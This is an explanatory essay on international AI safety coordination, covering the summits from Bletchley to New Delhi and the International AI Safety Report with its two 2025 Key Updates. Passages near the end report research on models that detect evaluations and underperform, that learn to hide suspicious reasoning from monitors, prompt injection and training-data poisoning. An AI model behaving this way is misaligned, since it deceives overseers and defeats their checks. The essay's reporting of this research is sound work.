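# Scientific Channels for International AI Safety Coordination after the Paris Summit

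## From Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi: the summits and the expert documents beside them

Scientific channels for AI safety coordination are the reports, panels and meetings in which experts from several countries assess the risks of artificial intelligence and present their findings to governments. They developed alongside a series of intergovernmental summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The best known is the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as large language models and the agents built on them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short Key Updates in October and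 November 2025. Another group of scientists met in Singapore in April 2025 and drew up a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The Paris summit shifted the focus of the series from safety towards economic opportunity, but the experts continued to assess risk.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government under Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 100 people attended, and the subject was "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. On the first day, the participating governments issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It opens with the benefits of AI but is remembered for its warnings. According to the UK government's press release, the signatories agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control,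 above all in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had advised against even inviting China.

On the second day the countries agreed to support a scientific report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a one-page statement by the summit's chair, sets out the terms and lists 29 countries and the European Union as represented. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead the work and promised a secretariat. A group of AI academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the summit countries and other partner countries would advise. The report was to summarise the best existing research on the risks and capabilities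 of frontier models and identify where more research was needed, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. It was due to be published before the next summit.

Sunak said that he had taken the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, and that every country had committed to nominate experts. A written statement to the UK Parliament recorded that all the attending countries welcomed the plan and wanted future decisions on AI safety to rest on evidence. None of this obliged any government to respond to the scientists' findings. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked the UK government for agreeing that the scientists "should have complete independence".

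Bengio's team presented an interim edition at the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers went beyond Bletchley by undertaking to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as reported in Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The leaders also agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. China is not among the signatories of the leaders' texts, so the more detailed Seoul agreement rested on a different group of countries from the broad one at Bletchley.

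### Paris

France hosted the next summit, with India as co-chair, on 10 and 11 February 2025, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. It had over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, making it more than ten times the size of Bletchley. In *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli wrote that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Experts still discussed risk in Paris, but mostly outside the main summit. Caroli counted around 100 side events, some of them on loss of human control over AI. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks that participants had hastily moved to hotels around the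 city.

The closing text was the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its six priorities were access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The word "safe" appears in two lists of adjectives, next to "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity. They did not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of control, catastrophic harm, or the thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul nine months before. Nor did they mention the International AI Safety Report, which had come out days earlier. They did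 mention the planned Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the United Nations.

Published counts of the signatories vary. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, and CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs. The list that the Élysée, the French president's office, issued on the day has 73 numbered lines. Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 states, including China and India. The remaining lines are organisations, among them the UN, a European consumer association and the AI company Hugging Face. The Élysée also told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, which may explain part of the difference. Six countries that were at Bletchley are missing from that first list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. A missing name does not prove a refusal,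 though Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries besides the UK and the US did refuse.

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the available accounts are second-hand. Caroli reported that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a story in the *Times* that the US had demanded a text with no reference to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. If that story is right, the Americans got only the first of these demands, because the final statement doesn't mention existential risk but contains a good deal about the UN and sustainability.

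The British government publicly gave the opposite objection. It agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated this in a July letter to Lord Effingham, another member, and added that the UK had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that the prime minister's office denied following Washington and that its spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. A footnote confines the statement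 to civil uses of AI, which leaves little room for national security. But that limit can hardly explain the refusal, since according to the same footnote the earlier summits were also confined to civil uses, and the UK had signed at those.

The US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke on the second day. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard and the US the partner of choice; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; AI must stay free of ideological bias and of use for censorship; and its growth should favour workers. He argued against early restrictions partly on grounds of competition, saying they would favour the incumbents and paralyse a promising technology.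 He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law for burdening American companies, and called for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangle it". His most widely quoted line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Most of these points concern what governments should do, but Vance also predicted that AI "will never replace human beings" and will make workers more productive. Researchers can collect evidence on that prediction.

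Observers disagreed over whether the change of subject was a loss. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that Paris had abandoned the purpose of the series, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also criticised the summit in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, but they welcomed the move away from a safety rhetoric centred on existential threats. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a return to existing multilateral work such as the planned UN panel.

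India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its theme was the benefits of AI and who gets them, and it ended with its own declaration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, took up this theme in his foreword to the Report's second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

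### Why keep the scientists apart from the ministers

Governments have a practical reason to want a scientific channel outside their own negotiations, because they can agree about evidence while disagreeing about policy. Two countries may accept the same test results on whether a model helps a novice carry out a cyberattack, yet differ over whether to license the model, restrict its export or leave it alone. They would have to settle or blur that difference to agree on a joint ministerial text, but not to review the evidence together. The objections to the Paris statement concerned diversity, the environment, multilateralism and clarity about governance, and governments can disagree on all of these while holding the same views of what AI systems can do.

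Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A regular review lets governments return to the question as evidence comes in, and can in principle outlast a change of government or summit host. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities would change. He concluded that work on safety and security needed dedicated processes, close to technical and security experts, and that a narrow focus on the most advanced models would make American support easier to win.

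Evidence and policy are not entirely separate. Scientists disagree, and the first Report states that its contributors differed on questions "minor and major". Someone must also decide which risks to review. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition included. The stated reason is that other bodies, such as the UN panel, cover broader concerns. A reader who shares the Oxford scholars' view could reasonably see this as a political choice.

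The opposite worry is that the independence that lets experts write freely also lets governments ignore what they write, because no minister has to answer for it. A summit statement is usually vague and not binding, but each government is responsible for signing it or refusing to sign. Lord Effingham could ask in Parliament why the UK had not signed in Paris, and a minister had to reply in writing. If he had asked why the government was not acting on a finding in the Report, she could have pointed to the disclaimer at the front that the contents do not represent the views of any government that supported the work.

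### Three tests, four levels of uptake, three forms of endorsement

It helps to test a channel's content, participation and uptake separately, because a channel can do well on one and badly on another. In a hypothetical case, scientists from twelve countries publish a yearly review of AI and water supplies whose first edition reports that AI agents can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs pumping stations.

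The content test is whether the second edition keeps the risk findings that still hold. If it omits the pumping-station finding although no new experiment has contradicted it, the content has eroded. Changing or dropping the finding is fine if engineers have repaired the software and the second edition reports the repair.

The number of countries taking part can be a misleading measure of participation. The water review could grow from twelve countries to fifteen and still be worse off if the one country that left is home to the companies that build the agents.

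Uptake is what policymakers do with the result. It has four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Mentioned. A minister welcomes the water review in a speech.
2. Cited as evidence. A parliamentary committee argues that pumping stations are exposed, and gives the review's finding as its ground.
3. Wording or structure adopted. A regulator copies the review's definition of an "agent" into its guidance, or sorts the risks under the same headings.
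4. A decision that can be traced to the document. A government orders its water companies to take the pumps off the internet, and names the review in the published reasons for the order.

The upper two levels are the hardest to establish. Similar wording proves little if the regulator and the scientists both borrowed from another text. Decisions can be traced only through a paper trail, and officials who act on a review without saying so leave none, so any count at the fourth level is likely to be too low.

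"Endorsement" needs the same care, because people use the word for three different acts. A government may commission a document, as when one country's water ministry pays for the review, appoints its chair and lends it staff. It may nominate an adviser, as when another ministry sends a hydrologist to comment on the drafts, though the authors need not accept her comments. Or it may approve the text, as when delegates from all twelve countries go through the summary and accept it, after which their governments cannot easily disown the finding about the pumps.

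The Bletchley mandate provided for the first two. The UK commissioned the Report, governments and a few international organisations nominated the Expert Advisory Panel, and Bengio remained responsible for the text. For the 2026 edition the panel gave "technical feedback only". Ministers have contributed forewords to both editions, but a foreword does not commit a government to the findings. Thirty governments each nominated an adviser to the first Report, but that does not mean that 30 countries "backed" it.

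## The January 2025 International AI Safety Report at the Paris summit

The UK government published the first full edition of the Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. At the time, the British and French governments both described it as groundwork for the summit. Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, wrote a joint foreword calling it "a global reference point" for leaders. In a launch statement quoted in Electronic Specifier's *First International AI safety report*, Chappaz said the Report's insights would "inform crucial discussions" in Paris.

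### How the Report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) is a short list of principles and procedures for the interim edition and the first full one. It gives the chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the final wording, and everyone else has an advisory role.

Publicity for the first edition spoke of 96 experts, or about 100. The contributors whom Bengio listed at the front had quite different jobs:

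| Group | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Sets the scope, picks the writers, settles the text |
| Writing group, with its scientific lead and lead writer | 30 | Drafts the text |
| Senior advisers | 32 | Give the writers direction and advice |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | Comments on drafts |

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one person, together about a third of the 96 contributors. The United States chose Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the UK, France and the EU also chose officials. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. Writing ended while Joe Biden was still US president, and the Report came out nine days into Donald Trump's second term.

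Bengio began by appointing the writers and senior advisers, while a secretariat handled the recruitment. The writers then reviewed scientific, technical and socio-economic research published before 5 December 2024. They included work that had not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to rely on peer-reviewed papers alone, but they set criteria for a good source, such as describing its methods clearly and discussing objections in good faith. The panel had to meet at least twice during the drafting, with Bengio presiding. The secretariat collected the panel's comments and coordinated the edits. Fourteen companies and 19 research and civil society organisations also commented as outside reviewers. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI.

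If panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat try to reach a consensus. If that fails, he decides, so a government's nominee cannot block a sentence. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the different view.

Eight of the secretariat's ten named staff worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the other two at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio is based. The British state holds the copyright. Officials and a Sony executive sat on the panel, companies reviewed the text, and civil servants advised Bengio on making it suitable for policymakers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the first edition, therefore goes too far, if taken literally, in claiming there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It would be more accurate to say that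 none of them could control the content. This fits the page's own explanation that the chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it "where needed".

According to its disclaimer, the Report does not represent the views of governments, its chair, or any individual writer or adviser, though Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for it. A literature review has to describe positions that its editor rejects, so Bengio can be responsible for the text without sharing every view in it. Similarly, a UK government notice gives panel members the task of promoting the findings in their own countries, even though their governments have not adopted those findings.

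### What the first edition found

The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and described how strong the evidence was for each. Among the malicious uses, fake content was already doing harm. Deepfake pornography, AI-generated child abuse material and fraud by voice imitation were commonly reported, though nobody had reliable statistics. AI also made persuasive political content easy to produce, but there was little evidence on how widespread or effective campaigns using it were.

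The evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons was newer. AI systems could handle cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity, and researchers had built some that found and exploited certain vulnerabilities on their own. Whether this favoured attackers or defenders remained unclear. In one set of experiments, an AI system's plans for producing biological weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. In response, one company raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". Making such a weapon still took considerable resources and expertise. The International AI Safety Report added that a full assessment was difficult because governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

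Malfunctions are harms that nobody intends. Some were already familiar, such as false medical or legal advice and bias by race, gender or political opinion. The most contested was loss of control, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. There was broad agreement in January 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but researchers had seen modest progress in the abilities it would probably require, including programming, gaining unauthorised access to computers and evading human oversight.

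Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI rather than a fault in any one model. The International AI Safety Report covered job losses, the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It also warned about dependence on a few companies. If banks and hospitals relied on the same systems, a single bug could disrupt them all at once. The evidence for these risks was also uneven. Energy use was clearly rising, for example, but researchers had found no widespread privacy violations linked to general-purpose AI.

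The International AI Safety Report described some progress on remedies but also large gaps. No training method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Developers tested their models mainly with "spot checks" in particular situations, which often missed hazards because real-world conditions differ. Outside evaluators usually needed more time and better access to the models than companies gave them.

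### Disagreements and the evidence dilemma

The experts disagreed most about how fast AI would improve, and they left the range at "slow to extremely rapid". They largely agreed that progress so far had come from "scaling", in which companies train models with more computing power and data. The computing power used to train the leading models had grown about fourfold a year. If that continued, some models would use roughly 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest model of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The experts disagreed about whether further scaling would fix the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long computer tasks and in the physical world.

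Other disagreements partly follow from this one. Some experts thought that risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. Experts agreed more on which questions researchers should answer next, including how to measure progress reliably and which risk thresholds should trigger safeguards.

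This uncertainty creates an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must choose between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma is harder when capabilities advance suddenly. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of the tools becoming available. A school that waited for good data before responding would have had it only after the cheating was widespread.

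Companies and governments were trying two approaches to this dilemma. One is to agree in advance that a certain test result will trigger a certain safeguard, so that nobody has to decide under pressure. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Both depend on good tests, but the International AI Safety Report found that existing tests often overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Some of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies, which share only limited information about their models. Governments could ease the dilemma somewhat by getting access to that information, without waiting for new research.

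The dilemma affected the first edition before it was published. After writing closed on 5 December, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model called o3. Bengio could not ask 96 people to revise their work in a few weeks, so he added a two-page chair's note. He reported that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and had beaten many human experts on some of them. It had also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many others had until recently thought out of reach.

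Part of the reason was "inference scaling", which means letting a trained model use more computation on each problem, for instance by writing out longer chains of reasoning. This makes models expensive to run, but Bengio pointed to R1, a model released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that costs were falling. He asked readers to remember that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments. But he cautioned that there was no public information on how o3 performed outside tests, and none to confirm or rule out major new risks. The yearly report was already partly out of date when it was published, a problem that the shorter Key Updates would address later in 2025.

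### Reception in Paris

Before the summit, Bello (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote that the Report was expected to be presented there. Bengio presented it in Paris, but mostly at events around the summit. On 6 February he spoke at the École normale supérieure, and he also joined a panel at a Tony Blair Institute forum. On 11 February, the day heads of state and government met in the Grand Palais, he presented the Report at a conference held by Renaissance Numérique (2025), with Microsoft among its partners. Caroli, writing for CSIS, called him "omnipresent at the side events", and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the organisers had relegated discussion of the Report to "a back room". The UK government's web page describes the Report as "presented at the AI Action Summit", which is fair if the summit includes the week of events around it.

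The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* set out three public goods that the organisers wanted the summit to produce: science, solutions and standards. They wrote that Bletchley had started an effort to establish the first, "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence", and that it was now time for the other two. They were probably referring to the Report, though they did not name it. They also described the scientific work as further along than the scientists did. In the Report's introduction, published days earlier, the experts had written that a consensus on the risks of advanced AI was "still being forged".

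The final statement, as the previous section noted, does not mention the Report. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, one paragraph acknowledges existing work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, and the Report could have been included there. The signatories could also have cited it on jobs, market concentration and the environment without mentioning catastrophic risk, since all three were among the statement's priorities and the first edition has a chapter on each. Of the 30 countries that had nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 are on the Canadian list of signatories, so nominating an adviser did not lead those governments to mention the Report in the text they signed.

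*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a second commentary published by RUSI, complains that the summit sidelined the Report's scientists beneath banners promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, thought the Report was well done and France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". Knott, in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of university lecture slides from New Zealand, noted that the Report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris but that this "didn't happen". Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, was more hopeful. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), she thought the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official part of the event made no tangible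 progress.

The Report proposes no rules and, by design, recommends no policies. The last of its three main parts covers technical methods for managing risk. In defence of the organisers, the account on AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a more pragmatic summit that "looked to tools not rules". That contrast fits some of Bengio's public statements better than it fits the Report.

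The Chinese response was friendlier than the headlines suggested. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University, shared a panel with Bengio at the Tony Blair Institute's forum. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, whose Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted that she had not finished it. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the university's own account, she says that the Report received much attention in China. She also describes as thought-provoking its closing point that the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's path.

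Fu Ying and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI. Fu Ying argued that it was safer because outsiders could find and fix problems. Bengio argued that criminals could misuse it, though he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. The first edition contains both arguments. It notes that when a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, researchers can find flaws more easily but nobody can recall the copies. Both sides could start from the wide agreement it reports that the right measure is "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that already exists from other models and technologies.

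Speakers and panelists at the Paris summit mentioned the Report, but the official text went no further. The Report's future did not depend on the summit, because the UK government had announced when the Report was published that it would continue to provide the secretariat until the countries agreed on a permanent home, and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. Caroli noted that the host institute became the AI Security Institute days after the summit.

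### A chair who is also an advocate

According to an AFP story in Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), Bengio called for heavier international regulation while presenting the Report at the École normale supérieure, and doubted that the world would get through this "without government intervention". He was most frightened by "the possibility that humanity could disappear within 10 years". These were his own views, not findings of the Report, which the rules require to be neutral on policy. The caption under the story's photograph nevertheless credited the Report with having "pushed for tighter regulations", which would lead readers to mistake a scientific review for policy advocacy.

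The objection concerns more than appearances, because Bengio chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, so he could in principle tilt the result without writing a false sentence. His own description of the work gives some ground for concern. On his website, he wrote that the Report examines what AI might do if governments and society at large "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". This assumes more collaboration is the answer, whereas the official rules require only an objective summary of the evidence.

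In Bengio's defence, the contributors included people known for doubting dramatic claims about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, a writer of the Report, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. They are the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. Contributors can be listed without having had any influence, so the text is better evidence that Bengio did not impose his opinion. He spoke of extinction within ten years, but the Report he approved records a broad consensus that existing systems could not escape human control, and it includes the view that such a loss of control is implausible. He has also tried to keep his roles as researcher and chair apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from February 2026, he argued for an international agreement explicitly as a researcher and not as chair. In Paris he seems to have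 separated the roles less carefully, or at least the press did.

Two weaknesses remain, though neither implies bad faith. The report usually attributes opposing views to "some" experts without estimating how many hold each, so a reader cannot tell whether those who find loss of control implausible are a small minority or half the field. Its account of the evidence dilemma is also slightly lopsided. It warns that waiting too long could make a risk impossible to reduce, but the only downside it gives for acting too early is that measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary". Vance argued in Paris that early regulation could kill a young industry, which would be a much larger harm. The report leaves the benefits of AI outside its scope and does not discuss how regulation might affect AI development, so it provides no basis for weighing his argument.

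## The two interim updates of October and November 2025

The chair's note on o3 was an improvised fix. Later in 2025, Bengio's team began producing Key Updates between full editions. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November. The British government published both, as it had the full edition.

### Why the team added them

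In his foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, which is too fast for a yearly report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) added in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people get used to each advance, which makes it hard for them to judge how fast the field is moving. In January 2025, "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were new and it was unclear what they would lead to. By October, millions of people used them every day and took them for granted. Bengio also described the first update as a bridge to the next full edition, due before the New Delhi summit (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

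The updates had the same chair and secretariat as the January edition, and an advisory panel from the same number of countries and organisations, but fewer people worked on them. Thirty people drafted the January edition, 18 drafted the first update and 13 drafted the second. The January edition had 32 senior advisers and the updates had 23, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The larger difference is in outside review. The January edition lists 33 companies and organisations that commented on it. Neither update has such a list, and the acknowledgements name only five individual commenters in October and three in November. There may have been more consultation than this suggests, because the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) credits four Australian civil society and industry groups as contributors. Neither update records how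 often the panel met or how long its members had to comment, so readers can learn less about the review process than they can from the full edition.

### The First Key Update

The October update reported large gains on tests of mathematics, science and programming. In July 2025, several models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. By August, the best models correctly answered about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in over 100 subjects, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024.

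Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, and from letting models spend more computing power on each question, rather than from larger models. These methods work best where a computer or a mark scheme can easily check the answer. A rule that singles out models by the computing power used in training would miss improvements that developers make afterwards, though Bengio and colleagues only hint at this.

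The update also reported that AI's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Researchers measure task length by timing skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks. Bengio and colleagues started their comparison later, at about 40 minutes in January 2025, and both versions imply a doubling roughly every four months. A model with a two-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can do a person's work for two hours without help.

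Results in realistic settings were much weaker. The best AI agents (systems that use tools and act with little supervision) completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in customer service simulations. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. The evidence on programmers was mixed. Large workplace experiments found that developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but a controlled study of 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well found that the tools made them 19% slower.

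Three companies had meanwhile tightened their safeguards against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could not rule out that more testing would. OpenAI also released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with stronger protections because it could not rule out that they would help a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind added measures to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after judging the model's technical knowledge to be an early warning sign.

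These decisions partly address the evidence dilemma. The companies acted on inconclusive results instead of waiting for proof of danger, which shifted some of the burden of proof toward showing that the product was safe. But they also ran the tests, chose the thresholds and wrote the documents that the update relies on. The update marks company sources with an asterisk, and every source for the three decisions has one.

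A few studies had found that some models recognised when they were being evaluated and changed their answers, in some cases performing worse than they could. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result reveals little about how it will behave with customers, and company safeguards that depend on that result would fail to trigger. The update noted that nearly all the evidence came from laboratory experiments and theoretical models, and that other research had found these abilities too crude to cause harm in use. The press release said that models "increasingly demonstrate strategic behavior while being evaluated" but left out the laboratory caveat.

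### The Second Key Update

The Second Key Update notes that every known safeguard has flaws, so developers combine several, an approach called defence-in-depth. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check requests and answers, and monitor what happens after release. If one filter misses a tenth of harmful requests, a second also misses a tenth, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. But an attacker can design a request to beat both filters, and the Second Key Update cites research in which such attacks got through several layers of safeguards.

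Companies reported that their models had become better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone crafts an input to get around the safeguards. But skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard that looks strong in a single test can still fail against a persistent attacker. Other researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts, whatever the model's size. Such an attack may take far fewer resources than defending against it.

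Monitoring has a similar weakness. Developers can check the reasoning steps that some models write out for signs of bad intent. But if they train the model on what they find, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps while still producing the same unwanted answers. This also limits what monitoring can do about models that recognise when they are being tested.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. Safeguards on such models are hard to make permanent. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others can reverse this with a little further training. The update found it more promising to remove harmful material from the data before training. Stephen Casper, who helped write the update, is a co-author of the main study it cites for this. Experts in a small field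 often cite their own work, but this is a reason to want outside reviewers.

The number of companies with a published or announced safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These frameworks describe how a developer will test its most capable models and which results will lead to stronger protections, restricted access or a pause. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They come from several countries, but none is Chinese. The update does list the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

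The second update treats the number of frameworks as weak evidence of safety. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study it cites found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Companies also lack a clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable, so their thresholds often rest on judgement rather than measured harm. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) states that the effectiveness of these commitments "is unknown".

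*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January edition, argued that the experts focused mainly on technical remedies and that a reliable AI system is not necessarily a safe one. This criticism also applies to the second update. Its first half covers how to make models reliable and hard to misuse, and leaves it to the 2026 edition to discuss how society can withstand or recover from harm. The second half covers rules and institutions, but mostly in terms of transparency, testing and reporting. It gives little guidance, for example, on what a hospital that depends on an AI system should do when the system fails.

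### How quickly the figures aged

The first update's figure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was out of date on the day of publication. The update gives the best score as over 60%, up from about 40% in late 2024, but according to the PR Newswire release of the same day, models had passed 70% since the text was finalised. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam dated from August and was also about two months old, roughly the same delay as in the January edition. The updates reduced the time between reports more than the time it took for evidence to be published in them.

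The coding score later became much less informative. The update had warned that models may have memorised some of the problems, after one analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that an OpenAI audit confirmed that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

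About 30% of the chemistry and biology reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong, according to the title of an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse that the first update cites. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong reference answer loses the mark, so a score of 26% is less precise than it looks.

FrontierMath, another hard exam, consists of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio and colleagues put the best score in October 2025 at about 25%. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, reported the UN scientific panel's finding that performance rose from 19% to 88% in a year. The two figures may not be strictly comparable. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, described a corrected set of problems, after errors had turned up in 42% of the originals. Such a correction can move a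 score by some points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 25% to 88%.

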